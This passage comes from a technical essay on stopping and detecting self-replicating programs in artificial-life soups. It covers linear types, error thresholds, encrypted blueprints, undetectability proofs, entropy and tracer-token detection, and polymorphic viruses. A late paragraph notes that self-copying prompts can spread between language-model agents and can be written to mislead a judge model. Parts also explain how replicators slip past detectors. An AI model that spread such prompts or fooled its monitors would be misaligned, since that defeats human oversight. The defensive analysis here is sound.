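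A linear type system is stricter, because a program must use each value exactly once. The rule comes from linear logic, in which a proof uses up each assumption it relies on. A function that applies its input to itself breaks the rule, because it uses the input twice.

In a language of pure functions, the rule leads to a short proof. Measure an expression by counting its variables, function definitions and applications of one function to another. Each step of a computation feeds an argument into a function and removes three of these items:

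- the application
- the function definition
- the variable that the argument replaces

Each variable occurs only once, so applying a function moves its argument without duplicating it. Expressions therefore never grow, and one with 300 items must finish within 100 steps. No function can return two copies of an argument it receives.

The proof can support the strongest guarantee, that no replicator can exist, but only for a severely restricted language. Its programs all stop after a limited number of steps, so it can't express a general loop or carry out universal computation. A program also can't call the same function from two places. Practical languages therefore let programmers mark some values as reusable, and each exception needs checking.

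Linear types prevent copying only if the substrate also uses each program exactly once. The identity function uses its input exactly once, so it passes any linear type check, yet it fills AlChemy soups. When AlChemy applies function A to function B, it puts both back in the soup afterward, so B is used once as A's input and again when it is put back. In 1996 Fontana and Buss proposed a version based on linear logic that would conserve mass, but Kruszewski and Mikolov knew of no experiments with it.

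A second gap is that most languages let programs freely create plain data such as bytes. A function can use a byte once, to check which of the 256 values it has, and then return two new bytes with that value. A program could copy its own description this way, one byte at a time, and von Neumann's scheme would work again if the program could also get the description to run.

Rust, a widely used programming language, has a looser version of the rule. A program normally can't use a value after passing it on, but values of some types, including bytes, can be copied. The rule prevents many memory errors, but a Rust program can still read its own file from disk, write a copy and run it.

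## Controlling errors in copying

A designer who lets programs copy themselves can still control how accurate the copies are. Copying errors can turn a program that doesn't replicate into one that does, and they supply the variation that natural selection works on. If there are too many errors, the copies stop working and the replicator dies out.

Controlling copying errors does little to prevent a first replicator, at least in BFF, where replicators took over about as often with mutation switched off. A designer could still add enough noise to destroy replicators, or make copying so exact that they can't evolve.

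### Sources of variation in Tierra

Ray wanted his programs to evolve, so he built faults into Tierra's virtual computer:

- It flipped random bits anywhere in memory, usually one for every 10,000 instructions executed.
- It flipped random bits in new copies, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.
- It occasionally carried out an instruction wrongly. An increment, for example, might add two or nothing instead of one.

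At these rates, between one in 12 and one in 31 copies of the 80-instruction ancestor contains a copying error. Background bit flips add a similar risk. When memory is full of ancestors, they execute roughly 300,000 instructions in total while each reproduces once. In that time, about 30 bits flip among the 60,000 instructions in memory, hitting about 4% of the programs. An increment that misfires inside the copying loop can also make the loop skip an instruction.

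Ray wrote that Tierra would have no evolution without mutations at the outset. A run starts with a single ancestor, and exact copies of it provide no variation for selection to act on. Later in a run, switching off the hardware faults did not stop evolution, because parasites kept scrambling code. Accurate hardware therefore prevents evolution only if the replicators also copy themselves accurately.

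Exact copying also doesn't stop selection among types that already exist, as Ray's mixture of 20 hosts showed.

### How much noise destroys a replicator

Suppose a replicator stops working if any of its L essential bytes changes. In each round of copying, noise changes each byte with probability u.

1. A program keeps all its essential bytes with probability (1 − u)^L.
2. Without noise, one replicator would become s replicators in a round, counting the original.
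3. With noise, it becomes s(1 − u)^L working replicators on average.

The population can persist only if this number is above 1. The noise level at which it equals 1 is the error threshold. The formula assumes that noise affects originals as well as copies, as Tierra's background flips do. If errors occur only in new copies, an intact original can keep reproducing until something else destroys it.

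To destroy a replicator that has eight essential bytes (L = 8) and doubles every round (s = 2), (1 − u)^8 must fall below one half, so the per-byte error rate u must exceed about 8.3%.

The default mutation rate in the 2024 BFF runs was 0.024%. This is probably the chance per byte per epoch, since mutations there replace whole characters and affect tapes whether or not the tapes run. If the replicator doubles once per epoch, a round of copying takes one epoch, and the threshold is about 350 times the rate in those runs. If it needs two epochs to double, the threshold falls to about 4.2% per epoch, still more than 170 times higher than that rate. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues likewise remark that their experiments stay far from the theoretical limit, because most self-replicators can be very small.

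The table shows the formula's results for replicators from several languages, assuming that each doubles every round. The last column gives the chance that a useful 64-byte program stays unchanged for one round at the same noise level.

| Replicator | Essential bytes | Noise needed to destroy it | Useful program survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forth one-byte copier | 1 | 50% | Practically never |
| Z80 block copy | 4 | 16% | 1 time in 65,536 |
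| Worked example | 8 | 8.3% | 1 time in 256 |
| RSUBLEQ4, shortest known | 25 | 2.7% | 1 time in 6 |
| SUBLEQ, shortest known | 60 | 1.1% | 1 time in 2 |

Noise destroys long programs before short ones, and most useful programs are longer than a copying loop. Useful programs could survive noise that stops copying loops only if the system stored them, and nothing else, with error correction. But a system that can tell trusted programs from the rest could refuse to run the rest, as code signing does, and would not need the noise.

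Tierra provides some evidence that copying errors can wipe out a population. Ray saw two communities die after long runs in which the average program grew about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. Both died shortly after the dominant programs went from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. In one, the last few replicators produced only sterile offspring. Ray suggested that the genomes "may simply have 'melted'".

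The formula fits this fairly well. If s = 2 and one error occurs per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, the longest replicator that can persist has about 690 to 1,730 essential instructions. The fit is rough because Ray does not report s and some instructions were probably not essential. A third community died abruptly when the mutation rate was raised to a high level.

Noise below the threshold may be worse than none, since it sped up takeovers in the BFF runs. It also favours sturdier replicators. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* cites earlier work showing that high mutation rates favour programs that tolerate mutation, even if they replicate more slowly. For example, suppose one replicator triples each round and has 32 essential bytes, while another doubles and has eight. At 1% noise, the first grows by a factor of 2.2 per round and the second by 1.8. At 3%, the first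 grows by a factor of only 1.1 and the second by 1.6. Raising the noise gradually would therefore select for compact replicators, which also resisted random changes best in the Z80 tests.

### Making altered copies fail

The opposite strategy lets replicators multiply but stops altered copies from working. People first proposed it for molecular machines, hypothetical devices that would build things, including copies of themselves, from individual molecules. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, published guidelines in 2000 stating that replicated information should be error-free. They advise designers to encrypt a self-replicating device's instructions so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the guidelines, make an inability to evolve one of their design goals in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004).

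A machine with an encrypted blueprint reproduces in two steps. It copies the encrypted text without interpreting it, then decrypts its own text to build the offspring's body. An error in copying makes the offspring's blueprint decrypt to garbage, so the offspring can't build anything. An error in building may make the offspring defective, but it still passes on an intact blueprint. Von Neumann's machine also separates copying from building, but in Ray's ancestor any error in the running code is also an error in the code it passes on.

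The cipher has to spread every change across the whole text. If it combined each byte with a byte of the key, one wrong byte would produce only one wrong byte, which is an ordinary mutation.

A checksum, a short number computed from a program's bytes, is an alternative that uses fewer resources. The system recomputes it before running the program. A randomly altered copy passes a 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion times.

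Error correction repairs altered copies instead of disabling them. The simplest method stores every byte three times and takes the majority value. If each stored byte has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, at least two of the three are wrong about 3 times in a million. Storing each byte five times reduces the chance of a wrong majority to about 1 in 100 million.

Ellery and Eiben propose error correction for machines that would build more machines on the Moon. Each would make two others per generation, giving about 2 million machines after 13 generations. They say that space systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in a billion, and that one in 10^15 is desirable. Copying a million-bit blueprint into every machine would introduce about 2,000 errors in total at the first rate, and most likely none at the second. They concede that on one interpretation error correction slows evolution without halting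 it. Error correction also makes replicators harder to destroy with noise. In the example above, storing every byte three times would raise the maximum length of a replicator that could persist from about 690 essential bytes to about 230,000.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, explains why exact copying prevents evolution by using Price's equation, a standard result in evolutionary biology:

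change in the average trait = covariance(relative fitness, trait).

If all replicators are identical, the trait doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero and nothing changes. He allows for one exception, which he calls "prions", after the misfolded proteins that pass on their shape. A robot arm that lacks one atom might build arms that lack the same atom, although the encrypted instructions stay intact. He doubts that such errors would matter much. In his example, the faulty device copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000, and would take about 3,200 years to double its numbers relative to the others.

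Yudkowsky also argues that nanodevices would run out of atoms after only a few generations, leaving evolution little time. In a soup, replicators keep overwriting one another and the generations never run out, so this argument doesn't apply. Software faults can also have much larger effects than one missing atom. A single changed number can make a program copy itself ten times as often.

### Where variation can get back in

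The substrate should check programs for copying errors, for instance whenever it loads one. If the check is part of the replicator's own code, an error in the instruction that acts on the result can disable the check, and the mutant's descendants will then inherit any further errors.

A copying routine could defeat a checksum by computing a new one for each copy, because the new checksum would match the copy, errors included. Encryption has the same weakness if a program holds the key and re-encrypts its decrypted blueprint for its offspring. A digital signature avoids this if no program in the substrate holds the signing key.

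The substrate also has to check every program, because guidelines for builders would not cover a replicator that arose from random code. Such a replicator would not spend time on decryption and could adapt when conditions changed, so it might displace the protected replicators.

Variation can also enter through data that the program reads. Suppose a signed program copies itself along with a settings file that tells it to wait 50 seconds between copies. If an error changes the 50 to a 5, the signature is still valid, the copy replicates up to ten times as often, and its offspring inherit the setting. If the signed program is an interpreter, its data can be any program, and a population of programs could evolve in that data while the signed code stays the same.

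Signing the data too would close this gap, but then the program could never pass on anything it learned to its offspring. Ellery and Eiben accept a similar restriction for their lunar machines. They would fix the connection strengths in the machines' neural networks and stop the machines from transmitting to one another. Fixing the strengths creates a practical problem, because circuits vary in manufacture and need some adjustment afterwards.

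Freitas and Merkle describe the broadcast architecture, another way to keep the instructions out of the replicators' control. Each machine carries no blueprint and receives its instructions from outside. Every generation works from the same master copy, so blueprint errors can't accumulate, and replication stops when the broadcast does. For programs, the equivalent would be a rule that every new copy must come from a central server. The server's operator would then control all copying, and an error or an intruder there would affect every new copy.

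Exact copying also offers limited protection against deliberate misuse. In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Jacobstein (2006) admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most built-in controls. Anyone with the signing key can release an improved replicator, and the system will copy it as accurately as the old one.

A replicator can also become dangerous without evolving anything complicated. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, a reader imagines devices that replicate until a separate circuit shuts them off. One mutation that disables the circuit would be enough to start unlimited growth. Encrypting the blueprint would block such a mutation in the instructions, but a faulty part or an unprotected setting could still make the shut-off fail.

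A designer can test for some of these failures before releasing a replicator. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Yudkowsky asking whether anyone has audited a design against its probable mutations. A 64-byte program has 16,320 variants that differ in one byte and about 131 million that differ in two. At a million tests a second, testing both sets would take a little over two minutes, and testing the 690 billion variants with three changed bytes would take about eight days. Ellery and Eiben note, citing experiments in Avida, that a replicator can't evolve if every possible mutation stops it from replicating.

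The audit covers only replaced bytes in one program at a time. It would miss the scrambling of code between programs, which kept Tierra evolving, and the designer would have to repeat the audit for every program allowed to replicate.

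## Detecting replicators that arise anyway

A designer who can't rule out replicators can still offer a qualified guarantee of detecting one in time to act. The guarantee must be qualified because no program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it copies itself.

### What no detector can decide

Cohen proved this for viruses, and his argument is short:

1. Suppose a detector D accepts any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether the program infects others.
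2. Write a program P that runs D on P's own text, which Kleene's theorem says P can obtain.
3. If D answers "virus", P stops. If D answers "not a virus", P infects another program.
4. D is wrong about P either way, so no such detector exists.

A similar argument shows that no program can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. Each version runs the detector on the pair. If the detector reports that they are equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, and otherwise they behave identically. Watching what programs do doesn't avoid the problem either. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits Cohen's definition of a virus, and whether it does this depends on its input, so a detector would have to evaluate that input.

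Cohen thought that for any particular virus, some detector could catch it. His example virus writes 1234567 on the first line of each infected file, so a scanner can find it by checking that line, but the scanner fails if somebody changes the mark to 123456. In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), Chess and White describe a virus that no detector can catch without sometimes making mistakes. Before spreading, each copy runs one of its own subroutines on itself and stops if the answer is "true". Otherwise, it replaces that subroutine with a random program and spreads.

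Each copy of the virus contains a random program, which could be anything, including any detector written for this virus. That detector is wrong about the copy that contains it. If it classifies the copy as infected, the copy stops and so isn't a virus, but if it classifies the copy as clean, the copy spreads. The proof still works if the detector is allowed to mistake one virus for another.

Chess and White expect their result to have little practical effect. Nobody would complain if a scanner flagged a program that differs from a virus only in stopping itself. The theorems rule out a detector with no misses and no false alarms, but they allow one that makes a few mistakes of either kind.

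Real scanners mostly look for viruses that somebody has already analysed. If the virus never changes, this is easy, since finding a fixed pattern of M bytes in a program of N bytes takes at most N + M steps. Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses is NP-Complete*, shows that it becomes hard for a virus of limited length that changes as it copies itself. His virus carries a logical formula, a true-or-false flag and a counter. Each new copy tests the formula on the next combination of values, sets the flag to true if the formula holds, and adds one to the counter. For the formula (x₀ or x₁) and not x₀, the first four copies are:

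| Copy | x₀ | x₁ | Formula holds | Flag | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False | No | False | 1 |
| 2 | True | False | No | False | 2 |
| 3 | False | True | Yes | True | 3 |
| 4 | True | True | No | True | 4 |

To decide correctly whether the version with a true flag and a counter of 4 descends from the original, a detector must work out whether any combination satisfies the formula. This is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, so detection is at least as hard. With 100 variables, the virus would need about 10^30 generations to try every combination, though its text would be only slightly longer.

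Spinellis also points out an easy way around it. A scanner could report every program that contains this formula and copying code, whatever the values of its flag and counter. It would run quickly, and its only errors would be false positives on versions that the virus could never produce, which few people would mind.

### Programs with a limited running time

Cohen's proof assumes that programs can run for an unlimited time. In *A framework for modelling trojans and computer virus infection*, Thimbleby, Anderson and Cairns consider the conventional undetectability results too pessimistic because real computers are finite.

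A BFF interaction ends after the simulation has read 8,192 characters, so a detector outside the soup can run any program with any partner to the end and see whether a copy results. A program P can't contradict this detector by running it on itself and doing the opposite. The detector would have to run P for 8,192 characters, and P would reach its own limit before the detector finished.

The answer covers only that partner and that interaction. There are about 10^154 possible 64-byte partners, far too many to try. A program can also copy part of itself in one interaction and the rest in a later one, since the tapes keep their contents between interactions.

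Bueno, Compton and colleagues, in *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively*, examine how such limits affect a related question, whether a program will ever unpack hidden code and run it. Without limits, the question is undecidable. With limited memory, it is decidable because a computer has finitely many states, so a program that runs for more steps than there are states must be in a loop. Two joined BFF tapes, their two heads and the instruction pointer have about 10^314 possible states, so running a program for that many steps is infeasible. With limited time, the detector can try every input up to the limit, but deciding whether any input triggers unpacking within t steps is NP-complete.

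NP-complete problems can sometimes be solved in practice. Bueno and colleagues report that hardware engineers could verify designs with about 16 bits of state in the early 1980s and about 5,000 bits with newer methods. A pair of BFF tapes has 1,045 bits, counting the heads and the pointer, but self-modifying code may be much harder to verify than a typical circuit of the same size. Without a proof, a designer has to rely on tests that can give wrong results.

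### Compressing the whole soup

A soup full of copies compresses well, so the simplest test is to compress the whole soup and check whether the compressed size has fallen. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues refined this test because a soup without copies can also compress well if some byte values are more common than others.

Their measure, high-order entropy, starts with the Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of bytes with each value. This is the average number of bits per byte that a perfect code would need if it were based only on how common each value was. They then subtract the length of the shortest program that would output the soup, divided by the soup's length. No general method can compute the shortest program's length, so they used the size of the soup after compression with a standard program called brotli. The difference is the part of the compression that comes from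 repeated sequences.

The table works this out for several soups, in bits per byte, assuming an ideal compressor.

| Contents of the soup | Shannon entropy | Compressed size | High-order entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Half zeros, the rest random | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| One program of 64 different bytes, repeated | 6 | About 0 | 6 |
| The palindromic BFF replicator with 48 blanks, repeated | 1.4 | About 0 | 1.4 |
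| The 8080 replicator 01 C5, repeated | 1 | About 0 | 1 |
| A single byte value throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replicators have completely taken over in the third, fourth and fifth rows, yet the scores range from 6 to 1. In their mutation experiments, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues looked for a score of at least 1. A real compressor's output never shrinks to zero, so the 8080 replicators would score just below 1. Coreworld's mixture of MOV and SPL could also go undetected. If the two instructions filled memory in random order, the entropy and the compressed size would fall together and their difference would stay near zero. Recording the compressed size as well would reveal both cases.

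High-order entropy reveals a takeover but not the first replicator. Suppose a program of 64 different bytes spreads through an otherwise random soup of 131,072 tapes. By the same calculation, high-order entropy reaches 1 when the copies fill about 13% of the soup, or 17,000 tapes. A replicator that doubles every epoch reaches that number in 14 epochs and fills the soup in three more.

Lowering the threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms, because the score also changes for other reasons. In the BFF runs, the score rose consistently during the first 1,000 epochs and then usually fell. The test also suits a soup much better than an ordinary computer, which stores many legitimate copies of the same data.

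### Tracing each byte to its origin

The same team also labelled every byte in a soup to trace its origin. Each label, or token, is a 64-bit number that combines the byte's value with the epoch and position at which it entered the soup. A byte gets a new token at the start or when it mutates. A copy instruction copies the token along with the byte, replacing the token of the byte it overwrites. Adding one to a byte or subtracting one from it changes only the value in its token, so its origin remains traceable.

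A soup of 131,072 tapes starts with about 8.4 million distinct tokens. In a run where no replicator took over, this number gradually fell to around 3 million, where mutation added tokens as fast as accidental copying removed them. In a run where a replicator did take over, the number dropped suddenly, at the same time as high-order entropy rose. If exact copies of one program filled the soup, only 64 distinct tokens would remain, plus the roughly 2,000 that mutation adds each epoch at the default rate.

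Tracing the tokens also shows where the replicator came from, which measuring compression doesn't. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced them back to the tape and epoch in which the first replicator arose. This can only be done afterward, because nothing distinguishes that tape until its tokens begin to spread.

Each byte needs eight more bytes for its token, so memory use is nine times as high. The method also depends on recognising when a program copies a byte. SUBLEQ programs copy by subtraction, so the designer would need a rule for which token the result gets. On a processor like the Z80, the registers and the stack would need tokens too, because copied bytes pass through them.

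Cohen had proposed a similar record for shared computers, in which each file has a list of every user who has affected it. A user who suddenly appears on many lists might be spreading a virus. He warned that an attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it, although this slows the virus down.

### Running the suspect

A direct test can find a replicator before it spreads. Knierim and colleagues take a candidate program and run it in nine separate chains:

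1. Put the candidate in the first half of a 128-byte tape and random bytes in the second half, then run the tape.
2. Move whatever is now in the second half to the first half, fill the second half with new random bytes, and run the tape again.
3. Continue until the tape has run five times.

If the candidate doesn't copy itself, the second run starts with random bytes and the chain ends. If it does, the final tape holds the fourth copy in its first half and the fifth in its second.

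For the first halves, the test counts the positions at which at least three of the nine chains match the original program. For the second halves, it counts the positions at which at least three chains match each other. The lower count is the score, from 0 to 64, and a program that scores 48 or more counts as a replicator. The halves need different rules because some replicators reverse themselves each time they copy, so they match the original after an even number of copies but match only other reversed copies after an odd number.

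Random bytes score close to zero, because the chance that three of nine agree at a given position is about 1 in 780. The threshold of 48 allows for replicators that don't copy every byte. Knierim and colleagues report that their results barely change with any threshold of about 20 or more.

They describe one false negative and one false positive. The test misses programs that copy themselves to a shifted position, because it compares bytes place by place. It also wrongly flags a program that alternates the values 128 and 130, with a four-byte copier near the start. Each run moves the whole pattern two places along, so 56 bytes still match, but eventually the copier wraps round the end of the tape and breaks. The test would catch this if it used a longer chain of runs.

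The test would also miss Forth's one-byte copier, which can spread to every tape but would score only about 1. A threshold of 48 is therefore too high for a language with very short replicators. The test can miss unreliable replicators too. If each copy succeeds with a fixed probability and a failure ends the chain, the test detects a replicator that succeeds 90% of the time in about 97% of tests, and one that succeeds 80% of the time in about 61%. It detects one that succeeds 60% of the time in only about 3% of tests, even though that replicator could still multiply quickly. Once there are 100 copies, however, testing all of them would flag at least one about 94% of the time.

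The test also runs each candidate with only noise, so it misses programs that replicate only in groups. Testing every pair in a soup of 131,072 programs would take about 8.6 billion tests, roughly as much work as running the soup for 6 million epochs.

Thimbleby and colleagues argue that only a mechanism outside an infected system can reliably test it, because the infection could interfere with the test. The BFF detector runs outside the soup, but a human-written program may still detect that it is being tested. Thimbleby and colleagues cite "armoured" viruses for the Intel 80486 processor that could detect when they were running one instruction at a time.

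### Choosing how often to check

Testing one program takes 45 runs, in nine chains of five, or 50 if the published procedure is read as using ten chains. An epoch in a soup of 131,072 tapes has 65,536 runs, so testing every program once takes 5.9 to 6.6 million runs, or 90 to 100 times as many as an epoch. The ratio of running times may differ, because replicators usually run until the step limit while random programs often stop early.

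If the designer checks the whole soup every ten epochs, a replicator that doubles every epoch and appears just after one check has about 1,000 copies by the next, still under 1% of the soup. If the checks were 20 epochs apart, it could fill the soup before the next one.

Testing a random sample in every epoch works better for the same effort. A sample of m programs has a 95% chance of including a replicator once replicators make up about 3/m of the soup.

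| Programs tested per epoch | Extra work, in epochs | Copies needed for a 95% chance | Epochs after the first copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 131,072 | 90 to 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 13,107 (10%) | 9 to 10 | 30 | About 5 |
| 1,311 (1%) | About 1 | 300 | About 8 |
| 131 (0.1%) | About 0.1 | 3,000 | About 12 |

The table assumes that the test flags every copy in the sample. Testing a 10% sample every epoch takes as much computation as a full check every ten epochs, but it would probably catch the replicator within five epochs instead of up to ten. A 1% sample roughly doubles the computation needed to run the soup and still leaves about nine epochs before a takeover. On a grid, where copies spread only at the edge of a patch, much smaller samples would be enough.

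Looking for repeated strings first, and running the direct test only on the tapes that contain them, takes less computation. The strings must be long enough that they rarely repeat by chance. A random soup of 8.4 million bytes contains about 8,000 pairs of matching four-byte strings, but the chance that it contains a matching pair of eight-byte strings is about 1 in 500,000. Programs in a real soup also copy fragments without being replicators, so the direct test would still be needed.

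After an alarm, the designer should stop the soup before removing anything. Cohen warned that disinfected programs can be reinfected while the system keeps running, unless the removal spreads faster than the virus. Deleting everything written since a certain date doesn't require precise detection, but it destroys useful work, and a virus that waits a long time before acting may already be in the backups. A soup is easier to restore, because the simulator can save all 8.4 million bytes at regular intervals.

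### Repeated content on a network

Searching for repeated strings also works on networks, where a worm sends the same bytes from many machines to many others. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh et al., 2004) describes EarlyBird, a system that searched for such strings without knowing any worm in advance. It computed a fingerprint, a short number determined by the content, for each run of 40 bytes in the traffic. It kept only about one fingerprint in 64, selected by value so that a given string was either always kept or always ignored. When a string kept recurring, EarlyBird counted its senders and receivers and raised an alarm if there were at least 30 of each.

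A 400-byte worm contains 361 overlapping 40-byte strings, so the chance that EarlyBird would skip all of them is about 0.3%. A 64-byte replicator contains only 25, and the system would skip them all about two times in three. Detecting small replicators therefore requires shorter strings or less skipping, both of which use more computing resources. Popular files and standard message headers also pass repeatedly between many machines, so the system needs a list of exceptions.

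Most web traffic is now encrypted, which hides repeated content from anyone watching the network. Detection has largely moved to places where the content is unencrypted, such as email services, package registries and users' own computers. Scanners there compare files with patterns and fingerprints of known malware. Some also use fuzzy hashes, which give similar files similar fingerprints, so small changes don't hide a match.

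According to *Virus Antivirus Coevolution*, most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program and were shorter than 4 kilobytes, so early antivirus programs saved time by scanning only where viruses were likely to be. Searching for very short patterns causes false alarms on large disks, as it does in a soup. Spinellis notes that 18 gigabytes of music files would probably contain any given four-byte pattern.

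### Copies that change

Many virus writers avoid fixed patterns by encrypting the body of the virus with a new key for each copy, so that only the short decryption routine stays the same. Polymorphic viruses also rewrite that routine using equivalent instructions. Metamorphic viruses rewrite their entire code. Bueno and colleagues explain that tools that pack programs in this way defeat scanners because people write each signature by hand, while software produces the new versions automatically.

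Encryption would weaken all three methods for soups. If every tape held a fully encrypted copy of the same program under its own random key, the soup would look random and its high-order entropy would be zero. But the processor needs an unencrypted routine to decrypt the program before running it. If the same decryption routine took up 16 of the 64 bytes on every tape, high-order entropy would be about 1.6, above the threshold of 1. The direct test would miss these copies because at most 16 bytes would match.

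Tracer tokens could do better at detecting a BFF program that copied itself and then scrambled the copy by adding to its bytes, because the tokens would keep their original epoch and position. A designer who counted distinct origins and ignored the byte values would still see the number fall. A replicator that built its encrypted copy without copying any byte would escape this test too.

A replicator that arises from random code is unlikely to encrypt itself at first. That may change if the designer deletes every program that scores 48 or more, because mutants that score 47 would survive and multiply. Occasionally changing the threshold, or also testing for shifted copies, would make such escapes harder.

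Self-copying prompts can change without encryption, since a language model can pass on the same instruction in different words. A second language model acting as judge, as in the study of prompts spreading between agents, can recognise a reworded copy, but the prompt it reads may be written to mislead it.

To detect encrypted programs, scanners often run a suspect file in an emulator, let it decrypt itself, and search the emulator's memory for known patterns. This works because the code must be decrypted before the processor can run it. But the emulator runs for a limited time, so a program that stays idle for longer will go undetected, as will one that recognises the emulator and doesn't decrypt its code.
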